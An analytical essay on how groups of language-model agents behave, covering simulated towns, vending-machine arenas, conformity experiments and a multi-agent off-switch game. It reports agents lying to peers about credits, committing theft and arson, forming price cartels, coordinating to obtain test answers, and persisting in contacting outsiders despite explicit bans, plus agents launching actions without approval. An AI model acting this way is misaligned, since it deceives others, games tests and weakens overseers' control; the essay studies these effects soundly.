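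The argument about who forms groups is the most convincing, but it doesn't imply that most groups will be ambitious. Suppose that 1% of agents have ambitious goals and 90% of them look for help, while only 5% of the others do. Ambitious agents will then make up about 15% of those looking for help, which is fifteen times their share of the population, but the other 85% will still have modest goals.

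The argument about spreading goals is weaker, because an agent that tries hard to persuade others may still fail. Anderson calls this part more speculative and says it is unclear whether ambitious goals spread more easily after accounting for how often agents try to spread them. As for survival, a goal can persist without being ambitious. A group that only wants the answers to a test may keep trying to get them for as long as the test lasts.

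The Hugging Face attack partly supports each side. The agents seem to have looked for one another mainly after getting stuck, and they rebuilt their message board after OpenAI unknowingly cleared it. But they kept to the modest goal of finding the answers to their cybersecurity tests, so they showed no sign of growing ambition.

Even if Anderson is right, ambitious groups need not be group agents. Ambitious agents might be more likely to join groups, or members might adopt one another's goals. In both cases, the goals would still belong to the members.

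### Reasons for restraint

Critch's worry that treating a process as an agent would cause confusion also applies to groups. In the lake example, each of the three agents only takes the fish the other two leave, which makes the group seem to be defending a target of 60 tons a month. Someone who believed the group had this target might try to negotiate with it or change its mind, when limiting each agent's catch would be enough.

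A group's description of itself is not good evidence of agency either. *When Models Identify as a Swarm*, an online essay about the Hugging Face attack, discusses how some of the agents called their group a "swarm", but deliberately leaves open whether it was one. In research on animals and robots, a swarm usually has no leader, and its patterns come from individuals following simple rules, such as copying their neighbours. Such a swarm need not have any aims.

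The essay suggests that agents may have picked up the idea of belonging to a swarm from the message board, which could have made them readier to copy others or take on tasks that didn't help them. If so, their belief that they were part of a group agent would help explain their behaviour even if it were false.

A reader of the essay proposed instead that the agents were trading favours, each helping others in the hope of getting help with its own task. The author replied that there was some evidence for both explanations. For example, one agent noted that helping a peer would not benefit its own task, but that the collective might find a method it could use. An experimenter could try to distinguish the two explanations by letting an agent finish its own task and then showing it a request from another agent. If the agent had been trading favours, it would have little reason left to help.

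## What changes when the agents or the setting are exchanged

On the environment-first view, replacing the agents should change collective behaviour little, while on the agent-first view it should change it a lot. Researchers can test this in a simulation by replacing the language model behind every agent and keeping the rules, or by keeping the model and changing the rules. In a human town, they couldn't swap in a different kind of person and keep everything else the same.

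### From one lake to larger groups

GovSim, the simulation behind the fishing example, was an early experiment of this kind. In 2024, Piatti and colleagues gave 15 models the same shared-resource problems. Only the most capable models of the time could keep a resource from running out, and even the best did so in fewer than 54% of runs. The setting mattered too, since agents did worse when they couldn't talk to each other.

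*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* lists several studies that built on GovSim. Curvo and colleagues repeated it in different languages, Piedrahita and colleagues added a way to punish, and Backmann and colleagues adapted it to the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other.

The same paper compares three more recent models in much larger groups. Each model wrote strategies for users who wanted it to act selfishly or serve the group, then turned the strategies into code so that up to 256 agents could play one game. The total payoff differed substantially between models, even though the rules were identical.

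The researchers then let simulated users copy the model and attitude of others who had earned more. In larger groups, selfish strategies took over and payoffs were low. Group size might matter because contributing can cost a player more in a larger group. In one of the games, the simulation doubles every contribution and divides it equally among the members, so a player who contributes one coin loses half a coin in a group of 4 but about 0.97 in a group of 64. Here the setting affects the outcome by determining which dispositions spread, as the food did in Shkolnikov's dish.

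### Five towns under the same rules

The most dramatic differences between models come from Emergence World, a simulated town that the company Emergence AI designed to run for weeks. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) describes five copies of the town with ten agents in each. Each agent had a role, such as engineer or conflict mediator, a lasting memory and more than 120 tools. Agents had to keep earning energy, and they died if it ran out or if the others voted to remove them. They could pass laws with 70% of the vote. The rules forbade violence, theft, arson and deception, but the agents had tools for punching, stealing and setting fire to buildings.

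In four of the towns, all ten agents used the same model. The fifth had a mixture of the four models. The crime figures below come from Emergence AI's web report, *EMERGENCE WORLD*, and cover 15 days.

| Model | Crimes | Agents alive at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 10 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 683 | 10 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 183 | 0 (the town lasted about four days) |
| GPT-5-mini | 2 | 0 (all died within seven days) |
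| Mixture of all four | 352 | 3 |

The Gemini and Grok towns both averaged about 46 crimes a day, but Gemini's total was far higher because the Grok agents had much less time. The GPT-5-mini agents hardly broke a rule and never voted, and they died because they didn't do the things that earned energy.

The Claude town had no crime but the most lies that the researchers could verify. Typically, an agent told several others that it had no credits left and would shut down unless they sent one, when the town's accounts showed that it still had some. Akkil and colleagues confirmed 18 such cases in the Claude town, 4 in the Grok town and 3 in the Gemini town. Allowing for how long each town lasted, the Claude and Grok agents told these lies about equally often. The models therefore don't fall on a single scale from well behaved to badly behaved, because which town looks worst depends on what is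 counted.

### What one run can show

Emergence AI ran each town several times and reports that the overall outcome was the same each time, although the numbers varied. But the published figures come from one run per town, which the researchers selected as representative. One run per town isn't enough to separate the effect of a model from chance. Of the four single-model towns, two survived and two died out. If the model made no difference and each town had an even chance of dying out, that split would still occur 37.5% of the time.

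Having ten agents in each town doesn't solve the problem, because they influence one another. Akkil told the magazine Shaastra, in *how ai agents societies evolve*, that an agent that receives a hug tends to hug others within the next hour, and that crimes spread in a similar way. One early punch could therefore set off many others, and a town with 683 crimes might have had far fewer without it.

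Repeated runs are much better evidence than a single run. If each model had three runs and a coin flip decided whether each town survived, the three runs would agree for all four models in only one of 256 such experiments. The company's statement that outcomes were consistent is therefore more important than any figure in the table. But judging how large the differences between models are would require comparing them with the differences between runs of the same model.

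Even a well-established difference between models wouldn't show that the setting was unimportant. In defining their measure of crime, Akkil and colleagues treat a high count under identical rules as a sign that coercive behaviour comes from the model rather than its environment. But the shared rules and tools may still help explain why the Gemini town had 683 crimes rather than none. The count includes only punches, thefts and arson that agents carried out with tools provided for those acts, so removing the tools would have reduced it to zero in every town. Akkil and colleagues themselves recommend having software block forbidden actions instead of relying on a model to refuse them.

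### The same models in different company

The mixed town gives some evidence about what happens when a model's neighbours change. The table shows the percentage of each model's actions that were crimes.

| Model | In its own town | In the mixed town |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 5.3% | 4.2% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 4.6% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.4% | 0.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 0.04% |

Grok's behaviour changed most. Its three agents in the mixed town committed 10 crimes in 2,277 actions, compared with about 105 expected at the rate in Grok's own town. Akkil and colleagues suggest that mostly peaceful neighbours restrained them. Grok agents may instead provoke one another, which three agents have fewer chances to do than ten. Adding different kinds of neighbours while keeping the number of Grok agents fixed would help distinguish these explanations.

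The evidence that badly behaved agents led Claude to misbehave is much weaker. Emergence AI's web report says that Claude agents took up intimidation and theft in the mixed town. But according to the paper, the two Claude agents committed only 3 crimes in 8,168 actions, all by the same agent.

Two of the three Gemini agents committed 216 of the 237 crimes that the paper attributes to particular agents (the web report gives a total of 352). Crimes made up 7.8% of one agent's actions, 3.1% of another's and 0.6% of the third's. All three used the same model in the same town, so something else, perhaps their roles or an early quarrel, caused the more than tenfold difference between the highest and lowest rates. Roles alone can't explain all the differences in crime rates, since the risk researcher's rate was 0.07% when it used Claude in the mixed town and 3.6% when it used Grok in the Grok town.

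Moving to the mixed town changes a Grok agent's surroundings, but only by changing the other agents, because the rules, buildings and tools stayed the same. The result therefore doesn't support the environment-first view, although it does suggest that an agent's behaviour depends on the other agents around it.

### A second round with newer models

Emergence AI released the results of a second round in September 2026. Inc. Russia reports eight towns, seven with a single model each and one with a mixture, but *AI agents lied, stole and voted to 'kill' peers in simulated experiment* (Barkley, 2026) reports seven in total. The models included Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Grok 4.3. Most towns ran for 16 days, but the Grok town again died out on the fourth day, when all ten agents had been without energy for 24 hours. A Bulgarian news report, *Нова притеснителна симулация*, attributes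 this to the agents' failure to cooperate.

Two Grok towns ended at the same point, which is better evidence than a single town would be that something about these models makes them poorly suited to this setting. The second run wasn't an exact repetition, because the company used a newer version of Grok.

This round also exposed the towns to the same sudden events. On the tenth day, every agent saw a forged memo from the town's administrator claiming that human lawmakers were about to shut their world down. According to Inc. Russia, the Gemini agents passed an act to preserve their legacy within 78 minutes. In the DeepSeek town, some agents checked the claim and published a correction after 2 hours and 45 minutes, while the Claude agents took two days to do so. With only one town per model, however, these differences in timing could easily have depended on which agent happened to look into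 the memo first.

The researchers also changed the setting of the Claude town while keeping the same agents, because the agents had decided that they needed to contact people outside the simulation and four real people had replied. The researchers imposed four rounds of restrictions, including an explicit ban in the agents' instructions, but the agents stopped pursuing contact only when the researchers closed off the means of doing so. The agents then took a collective vow of silence, and the number of messages between them fell by about 81%.

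Unlike the ban, closing the channel did not depend on the agents' willingness to comply. It also affected the agents' messages to one another, which the new limit did not restrict.

### Cartels in the vending-machine business

In Vending-Bench, a simulation by Andon Labs, an agent has $500 and a simulated year to run a vending-machine business. In the Arena version, several agents run machines at the same location. They can undercut each other's prices or negotiate deals (AI Engineer, 2026). According to *Andon Labs*, a page about the company's role in testing Claude models, the prompt included a threat to shut down agents that made less money.

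Futurism reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 formed a cartel in the Arena. Competition under threat of shutdown doesn't fully explain this, because not every model responded to it in the same way. Distill Intelligence's *andon labs*, a summary of the company's tests, says that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 beat Claude Opus 4.7 in the Arena without deceiving anyone. The setting therefore didn't require agents to lie, even to win.

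In Anderson's account, the lying and cartels stopped once Anthropic dropped certain business training, which suggests that this training had made the models prone to both. Later results are less consistent. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes deceptive and power-seeking behaviour in Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview, an improvement in Opus 4.8, and a partial return to it in Fable 5. The Japanese site TechFeed relays a report that Claude Opus 5 colluded with its rivals in an Arena round in July 2026.

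Andon Labs thinks that models misbehave when their training has rewarded them for it, and then justify their behaviour to themselves. That fits a disposition that comes and goes as the training changes. But successive releases differ in many ways at once, so comparing them is a poor test of any one part of the training. A better test would be to train two copies of one model, leaving the business training out of only one, and run both in the Arena many times.

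The setting changes behaviour as well. *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* reports that misconduct is more pronounced in the Arena than when an agent runs its business alone, and attributes the increase to competition, communication and weak oversight. Part of the increase is unavoidable, because an agent running alone has no rivals to form a cartel with.

### Seven agents and a varying shortage

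Few experiments change the agents and the setting separately. In *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, the physicist Neil Johnson did this with seven agents that repeatedly chose whether to try to use a resource. The resource could serve between one and six agents at a time and overloaded if more tried to use it. An agent gained a point if it used the resource when there was room or held back when there was an overload, and lost a point otherwise.

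Johnson varied the capacity and three features of the population: whether the agents used different language models, whether they learned, and whether they formed groups. Learning changed only the number that set how far an agent followed its model's forecast of demand. In the versions with groups, agents tended to join others with similar dispositions and leave groups that did badly.

When the resource could serve at most three agents, the simplest population, which had none of the three features, had the fewest overloads, and identical agents that learned had the most. When it could serve four or more, the populations that combined different models with learning did best, and at the highest capacities they almost never overloaded it.

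Johnson explains the reversal by the size of the groups that act together. The seven agents usually sorted themselves into two opposing groups of three and one agent on its own. One group is enough to overload a resource that can serve only two agents, while a resource that can serve four has room for one group and the single agent. Without the groups, more agents might try to use the resource at once, so forming groups helps when it is scarce. When it is plentiful, the groups make demand less even. In a version with 15 agents, group formation reduced overloads by 11.9 percentage points when there was room for 6, and increased them by 8.9 points when there was room for 10.

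Some agents benefited from the shortage. When the resource had room for only one agent, it overloaded in 91.5% of rounds, yet the agents that followed their forecasts won 84.2% of the time. Under Johnson's scoring, an agent can win by staying away from the resource when others overload it, so a high score doesn't mean that the agent often got to use it.

The simplest population did well without having to learn how scarce the resource was, because Johnson had already adjusted its agents to the scarcity. He set each agent's probability of trying to use the resource to the capacity divided by the number of agents. With room for two out of seven, each agent tried with probability 2/7, which leads to an overload in about 32% of rounds. He concludes that a city with seven electric vehicles and two chargers should give all the vehicles the same cheap software. That advice depends on somebody knowing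 both numbers and setting the software accordingly.

The models were also very small, with at most 410 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Johnson chose them because devices such as cars may have to run their software offline. He cites a test by Mori and colleagues in which GPT-4-turbo, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 played the same game and did worse than the small models. Johnson programmed the group formation himself, so the study shows how groups affect overload but not whether agents would form them on their own.

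### A social network with nothing added

Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Can We Fix Social Media?*, asked whether the familiar problems of social media come from algorithms that promote whatever gets attention. They built a bare platform without such an algorithm and filled it with language-model agents with political and personal profiles drawn from a survey of American voters. The agents, which could post, repost and follow one another, still split into partisan camps. A few accounts got most of the attention, and posts from more partisan agents spread further.

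The researchers then kept the same agents and tried six changes to the platform. Most helped only modestly, and some made another problem worse. For example, showing posts in chronological order spread attention more evenly but amplified extreme content.

One explanation is that reposting and following are enough to cause the problems. A repost puts an account in front of new people, some of them follow it, and its next post then reaches more people who might repost it. All six changes left this loop in place. The other explanation is that the models had learned from text people wrote on real social networks, where algorithms were already promoting content. The agents might have brought habits from those networks to a platform that did not encourage them.

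Trying another language model would do little to settle this, because most models have learned from similar text. A better comparison would use much simpler agents, as Gode and Sunder did with their random traders. Suppose the agents reposted at random from what they saw and followed some of the accounts they came across. An account with twice as many followers would have about twice as many chances to gain another, so early luck could give a few accounts a large lead even though no agent had learned anything about social media. If so, the platform could explain much of the unequal attention. But agents that ignored party would have no reason to sort themselves by it. The partisan camps must depend on how the agents respond to political content, and that response could come from the profiles or the training data.

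### Why neither factor has a fixed share

We can't meaningfully say what percentage of the crime in Emergence World was due to the model and what percentage to the town. The geneticist Richard Lewontin explained the problem for genes and environments in *The Analysis of Variance and the Analysis of Causes* (1974). If two people build a wall by each laying bricks, we can count how many each laid. But if one mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, it makes no sense to ask how much of the wall each one built.

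Suppose two models, A and B, manage many fishing lakes, some with a quota and some with open access. The table gives the proportion of lakes where fish stocks collapse.

| | Open access | Quota |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Model B | 0.1 | 0.1 |

A quota lowers the collapse rate only for model A, and replacing model A lowers it only under open access. With model A and open access, the collapse rate is 0.9. Replacing the model reduces it to 0.1, and adding a quota afterwards has no further effect. If the quota is added first, it produces the same reduction and replacing the model has no further effect, so the credit each change gets depends on the order. One could divide the credit equally, but that would be a convention rather than a finding about the lakes.

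Statisticians often calculate shares in another way, by measuring how much of the variation in an outcome is associated with each factor. Some of the variation may come from the interaction between the factors rather than from either one separately. If each model is used in half the lakes, the shares depend on how many lakes have open access.

| Lakes with open access | Due to the model | Due to the setting | Due to the interaction |
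|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 82% | 9% | 9% |
| 50% | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 10% | 5% | 47% | 47% |

Each model behaves the same way in every row, and the quota works equally well throughout. Only the number of lakes with a quota changes. A researcher who studied mostly unregulated lakes would correctly calculate that the model explained nearly all of the variation in outcomes, and one who studied mostly regulated lakes would correctly calculate that the model by itself explained little of it.

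Credit is easier to divide when the factors don't interact. If the collapse rate were 0.5 without a quota and 0.3 with one for model A, and 0.3 and 0.1 for model B, replacing model A with model B would reduce the rate by 0.2 with or without a quota. Adding the quota would also reduce it by 0.2 for either model, so the order of the changes wouldn't matter.

Emergence World fills in only one column of such a table, because all five towns had the same rules and tools. It can show that models differ in that town, but not whether they would still differ if the software blocked theft and arson. The lake example suggests that the missing column would help operators choose rules and developers choose models. An operator who can't control which agents will arrive has good reason to impose a quota, since it works for both models, while a developer who can't control where its agents will go has equally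 good reason to prefer model B.

In the lakes, model B is never worse than model A, so the choice between them is easy. Johnson's experiment gives no such ranking, because group formation helps at one capacity and does harm at another. Averaging his two results for 15 agents would give a reduction in overloads of only 1.5 percentage points, which would hide two large effects in opposite directions.

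## Whether a group can be predicted from its members

Granovetter's two crowds showed that it is risky to infer what people are like from what a crowd does. Developers of AI agents usually have to reason in the other direction, from thorough tests of one copy of a model before release to how thousands of copies will behave when they interact. Experiments on language-model agents show that testing one copy is often not enough, because a group does not always do what its members prefer. Some of these experiments also show what else a developer would need to find out.

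### The naming game

In the naming game, players try to choose the same word as a partner without agreeing on it in advance. Researchers use it to study how conventions arise, meaning shared choices that agents keep to because the others do. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) had groups of 24 language-model agents play the game with letters instead of words.

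The simulation picks two agents at random and shows both the same ten letters, shuffled separately for each. Each agent chooses a letter without seeing the other's choice. If the letters match, both agents gain 100 points; otherwise both lose 50. Each agent then learns what the other chose, and the simulation picks another pair. An agent's instructions include a record of its last five games and the goal of collecting as many points as it can. They don't mention a wider group, so no agent is trying to find a letter that everyone will use.

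Partners rarely chose the same letter at first, but letters that happened to produce a match spread until the whole group used the same one. This happened with each of the four models. Agents also reached agreement in groups of 200, and when they could choose from all 26 letters.

Some of the ten letters won far more often than others, although all were equally useful, and the favourites differed between models. Sometimes the agents' individual preferences explained the result. When they could choose from the whole alphabet, single agents overwhelmingly picked A, and so did the groups. But when they chose from ten letters that did not include A, single agents using Claude 3.5 Sonnet or Llama 2 showed no significant preference in their first choice, and their groups still favoured particular letters. Ashery and colleagues call this a collective bias.

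### How unbiased agents produce a biased group

The cause is easiest to see when agents choose between only two letters, Q and M. With no earlier games to remember, an agent using Llama 3.1 chose M in 50.8% of 10,000 trials, too close to half to count as a preference. It chose M 48.7% of the time in its second game and 56.3% in its third, and M had an advantage from then on.

This advantage comes from how the agents respond to past games. They nearly always repeat a letter that just succeeded, and after one failure they nearly always switch to the letter their partner used. After two failures in a row with different letters, the next move is less obvious, and the agents treat the two letters differently.

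| First game | Second game | Next choice |
|---|---|---|
| Agent M, partner Q | Agent Q, partner M | M, with probability 0.85 |
| Agent Q, partner M | Agent M, partner Q | Q, with probability 0.45 |

The two histories are the same except that the letters are swapped. An agent with no preference between the letters would have the same probability in both rows, but this one goes back to M much more readily than to Q. M therefore succeeds slightly more often, each success leads agents to use it again, and the group usually ends up using M.

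The difference between the two rows is a fact about a single agent, so it does not show that the group has a bias its members lack. An experimenter could discover it without any group, by writing an invented record of two failed games into one agent's instructions. The original test did not reveal it because it covered only the situation in which an agent has nothing to remember, and an agent in a group is in that situation only once.

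### Groups of different sizes

Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) used this idea systematically in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*. With two words and a memory of five games, an agent can have 1,365 different records, including the empty one. The researchers showed a model each possible record and extracted its probability of choosing each word. They then simulated groups using only these probabilities and random pairing. The results closely matched those of groups in which the model made every choice. In this game, at least, one agent's responses are enough to predict what a group will do.

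An agent's first choice doesn't predict what its group will settle on. Flint and colleagues tested four models on eleven pairs of words that carry social meaning, such as "her" and "his". Some groups of 24 agents strengthened a preference that single agents had, some developed one when single agents were neutral, and some settled on the word that single agents liked less. With "her" and "his", single agents of all four models started with nearly the same tendencies, but groups using Qwen or Phi settled on "her" and groups using GPT-4o or Llama settled on "his".

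The outcome also depended on the number of agents. When groups of GPT-4o agents chose between the words "White" and "African", the probability of settling on "African" rose steadily with group size.

| Agents in the group | Probability of settling on "African" |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.60 |
| 10 | 0.72 |
| 100 | 0.98 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 |

A few chance matches early on can decide the outcome in a small group, but in a large group chance averages out and a slight bias in the agents' responses decides it. Similarly, if each voter in an election independently has a 55% chance of voting yes, yes wins about 57% of the time with 3 voters, 84% with 101 and 99.9% with 1,001.

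The group size at which the outcome became certain ranged from two agents for one combination of model and words to about 10,000 for another. Size could also change which word won. Single Llama agents preferred "straight" to "gay", and groups reversed this preference only when they had at least six members. A developer who tested one agent and then groups of up to five would have missed the reversal.

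Flint and colleagues call these effects collective misalignment, by which they mean only that the group departs from its members' initial preferences. Choosing "her" over "his" in a matching game harms nobody. Groups could also choose differently from single agents in tasks where the choice has consequences, but they did not test such tasks.

### Agreement among a thousand agents

In the naming game, each agent knows only about its own recent games. De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024; final version in *Science Advances*, August 2026) studied agents that can see the whole group in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*. Öz (2026) describes the experiment in *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To*. Each agent starts with one of two meaningless options. Then, one at a time, the agents see what all the others have chosen and choose again. They have no memory,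 no reward for agreeing and no instructions to follow the majority.

Most of the ten models followed the majority anyway, and small differences grew until the whole group had made the same choice. The largest group that could still agree was about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, about 80 for GPT-4o and about 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Groups using Claude 3.5 Sonnet still agreed at 1,000, the largest size tested, so their limit is unknown. According to PsyPost's *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion*, the limit exists because most models' tendency to follow the majority weakened as the group grew.

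The limit of 80 is not a property of GPT-4o alone, since groups of 1,000 GPT-4o agents always agreed in the naming game run by Flint and colleagues. The two findings seem to conflict because the agents saw different things. An agent that can see everyone must read a list that grows with the group, while an agent in the naming game has at most five games to consider, whatever the group's size. The naming game also rewards matching. Someone who knew everything about how GPT-4o responds would therefore still need to know what the agents could see to predict whether a group would agree.

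De Marzo told Öz that the results show a basic ingredient of coordination, not an ability to work together on complex tasks. Following the majority is easy when neither option is better, but it becomes a problem when one option is better than the other.

### The arithmetic of conformity

Conformity is an agent's tendency to adopt what it sees most others choose. Suppose there are two options, and let *m* be the share of agents choosing the first minus the share choosing the second. It is 1 if everyone chooses the first, −1 if everyone chooses the second, and 0 if the group is evenly split. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, found that one formula describes well how likely an agent is to choose the first option when it can see the group:

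P(m) = ½ (1 + tanh(β(m + h)))

The function tanh is an S-shaped curve that rises from −1 to 1. The number β measures how strongly the agent conforms, and *h* measures its preference for the first option. If β is 0, the agent chooses at random. Physicists use the same formula for magnets, in which each atom tends to align with the others while an outside field pulls them all in one direction.

Take agents with β = 1.5 and a very slight preference for the first option, *h* = 0.033, so that β times *h* is 0.05. Faced with an evenly split group, such an agent chooses the first option with probability 0.525. If a very large group of these agents currently has a balance of *m*, their next choices will have an average balance of tanh(1.5*m* + 0.05). The group stops changing when this equals the balance it already has:

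m = tanh(1.5m + 0.05)

This is a mean-field equation, in which every agent responds to the average of the whole group and not to particular neighbours. It has three solutions, at about 0.88, −0.10 and −0.83. If *m* is −0.83, then 1.5*m* + 0.05 is about −1.2, and tanh(−1.2) is about −0.83, as required. The majority's pull contributes −1.25 to that sum and the agents' own preference only 0.05.

At −0.83, only about 8% of the agents choose the option they all slightly prefer. At 0.88, about 94% do. The middle solution is a tipping point, where about 45% choose that option. The table shows what happens on either side of it if, for simplicity, all the agents choose again at the same time.

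| Share choosing the first option at the start | After 1 round | After 2 | After 3 | After 5 | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 52% | 56% | 62% | 77% | 94% |
| 40% | 38% | 35% | 31% | 20% | 8% |

The agents and rules are the same in both rows, and only the starting split differs. A prediction based on a survey of the agents' preferences would be the same for both groups and badly wrong for one of them.

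### Which groups can get stuck

Not every group can settle on the option its members like less. If β is 1 or lower, the equation has only one solution, on the side that the agents prefer. If β is higher, a group can get stuck on the wrong side as long as the preference is weaker than a critical value:

h_c = √(1 − 1/β) − (1/β) artanh √(1 − 1/β)

Here artanh is the inverse of tanh. When β is 1.5, the critical value is about 0.138, roughly four times the preference in the example. The critical value is easier to interpret when converted into the probability that an agent would choose its preferred option if the group were evenly split.

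| Strength of conformity (β) | Strongest preference that the majority can override |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 1.5 | 60% |
| 2 | 74% |
| 3 | 93% |

With β at 3, a group can get stuck on one option even if its agents choose the other nearly 93% of the time in a balanced group. A strong preference therefore does little to prevent this when the agents also conform strongly.

De Marzo and colleagues drew this boundary on a phase diagram, a chart with conformity on one axis and preference on the other. They plotted nine models on it for each of 100 pairs of opposing opinions, from "cats" and "dogs" to positions on taxes and policing. For Gemma 3 27B, more than 60% of the pairs fell in the region where a group can get stuck. The figure was about 60% for a Gemini model and 30% for GPT-5 mini.

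They checked the diagram by running groups of agents. For 20 pairs per model, they started groups with 95% of the agents on the side the model liked less, and the boundary correctly separated the pairs for which groups stayed there from the pairs for which they recovered. Starting from an even split, 50 Gemma agents always came to support "gender self-identification" over "biological sex classification". When 90% of them started on the other side, nearly all the groups stayed there. But Gemma agents always moved to "renewable energy" over "fossil fuels", wherever they started, and agents using Llama 3.1 8B never got stuck on the gender question. (By "misaligned", De Marzo and colleagues mean only that a group holds the opposite view from the one it reaches when it starts evenly split.)

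A group can also get stuck in a new opinion after a temporary push. On the gender question, the researchers added 35 stubborn agents, which never changed their minds, to a group of 50 Gemma agents and later removed them. The group switched sides and didn't switch back. On energy, even 225 stubborn agents had only a temporary effect. For some pairs of opinions, adding fewer than one stubborn agent for every ten in the group was enough to switch it permanently. The ordinary agents had no memory, so the only trace of the episode was the opinions they could see each other holding.

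Ashery and colleagues had found something similar in the naming game. The share of stubborn agents needed to make a group abandon the letter it had settled on ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on the model and the letter.

The diagram is less useful for predicting a particular deployment. De Marzo and colleagues tried five ways of wording the agents' instructions, and the formula held for all of them, but the values of β and *h* shifted enough to move some pairs across the boundary. The effect of group size is also uncertain. In the earlier experiment with meaningless options, conformity weakened in most models as groups grew. In this one, which used different models and real opinions, conformity stayed about the same or rose slightly while preferences weakened, so larger groups would get stuck at least as easily as smaller ones. The agents could also only name one of two short phrases, and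 an agent that could explain why it disagreed with the majority might have more influence than the formula allows for.

### Ten thousand communities

Agents outside such experiments rarely see everyone else's choice. They hear from only some agents, and may trust some more than others. In *Physics of Agents*, El, Paeng and colleagues (2026) investigated whether a similar formula could still predict how agents behave under these conditions. They simulated more than 10,000 communities, most with 32 agents, that discussed either a mathematics problem with two possible answers or a political statement.

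Each agent had its own expertise or personality, and a network determined which other agents it heard from and whether they counted as friendly or unfriendly. In each of eight rounds, the researchers sampled every agent's answer five times to measure both its view and how firmly it held that view. Each agent then sent its connections a short message with its position and one reason for it.

Discussion changed the agents' views in systematic ways. On the mathematics problems, majorities that started out wrong switched to the correct answer more often than the reverse. On the political statements, three of the four models moved politically to the right. A poll taken before the discussion would therefore have been wrong in a consistent direction.

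To predict these changes, El and colleagues used a formula with three parts: the answers of an agent's friendly connections, the answers of its unfriendly ones, and the agent's own leaning on the question. They estimated the weight of each part from some of the communities and tested the formula on new questions. Agents rarely change their minds, so predicting no change is usually right. The researchers therefore gave changes of mind as much weight in the score as cases where the agent kept its view, which means that always predicting no change scores exactly 50% one round ahead.

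| What the prediction uses | Score one round ahead | Score for all eight rounds, from the starting opinions |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own leaning | 45–61% | 45–61% |
| Its leaning and the community's average opinion | 54–74% | 55–68% |
| Its leaning and the answers of its own connections | 75–86% | 61–77% |

The predictions in the first row are close to guessing for three of the four models. An agent's characteristics and the question's topic are little help in predicting its answer once it has started listening to others. Knowing the average opinion helps, and knowing which agents it listens to helps considerably more, at least when predicting one round ahead. The advantage shrinks over all eight rounds, and in one case it was only 0.3 percentage points.

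The formula also worked for kinds of network it had not been fitted to. In communities of 64 agents, half using GPT-5.6 Sol and half using DeepSeek-V4-Flash, it scored 80% to 82% one round ahead and 67% to 70% over the whole discussion.

El and colleagues then used the formula to predict how often communities would keep their first majority, switch to the other side or remain split. The predicted shares differed from the real ones by about 3 percentage points on average for mathematics and 5 for politics. The predictions were this close even though the formula exaggerated how often individual agents went back and forth, because most of those errors cancelled out across the group. The formula couldn't reliably predict what one particular community would do, and perhaps no method could, since the outcomes often differed when the researchers ran the same agents on the same question and network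 four times.

El and colleagues estimated their formula by watching agents inside groups, so their result is weaker evidence than Flint and colleagues' that a group can be predicted from its members. It shows that fairly simple rules describe how the agents respond to one another, but not that a developer could have discovered those rules by testing one agent alone. The formula also ignores the content of the messages. El and colleagues did not test whether it still works after someone cuts a connection or alters a message, which they suggest as future work.

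### Two agents that accept correction

Differences between one agent's behaviour and a group's are most worrying when they involve a safety property such as corrigibility, or accepting correction. Anderson noted that a group can lack corrigibility even when all its members have it. *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) proves this for idealised agents that calculate the best action, but does not test it on language models.

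The analysis starts from an earlier model of a single agent, which can act at once, ask a person and wait, or switch itself off. An agent that isn't sure whether its action would do good has a reason to wait, because the person will probably stop it if the action is harmful. The agent counts as corrigible if it expects waiting to turn out at least as well as acting at once or switching itself off.

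Now suppose a company has two agents, each in charge of one advertising campaign, and a manager who can approve or block both. Each agent expects its own campaign to make a profit of 0.48 on average and the other's to lose the same amount, though neither is at all certain. If both campaigns run, the first gets 40% of the budget and the second 60%. The manager knows the true profits but sometimes makes the worse choice. The table shows what the first agent expects the company to earn.

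| First agent's choice | Second agent launches | Second agent waits | Second agent scraps its campaign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch | −0.10 | 0.41 | 0.48 |
| Wait | −0.18 | 0.39 | 0.49 |
| Scrap its campaign | −0.48 | 0.01 | 0 |

A safety test of the first agent alone corresponds to the last column, where its best choice is to wait. In both other columns its best choice is to launch, because if it waits, the manager might approve only the other campaign, which it expects to lose money. Launching its own campaign rules that out. The second agent would wait if the first did, but it prefers to launch if the first launches. So both launch without asking, although each would have waited alone.

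Both agents want the company to do well, and neither is trying to escape control. They disagree about which campaign is good, and they don't fully trust the manager to choose correctly. If they knew all the profits and the manager never made mistakes, waiting would never be worse than acting.

Agrawal and colleagues also found that any number of individually corrigible agents will form a corrigible group if the value of two actions together is the sum of their separate values. The other agents' actions then add the same amount to the value of each of an agent's options, so its preference between them stays the same. But small departures from this condition can matter. Suppose an agent will wait unless it expects to gain more than 0.5 by acting, and it expects to gain 0.4. If acting alongside another agent brings a bonus of 0.15, the expected gain rises to 0.55 and the agent no longer waits.

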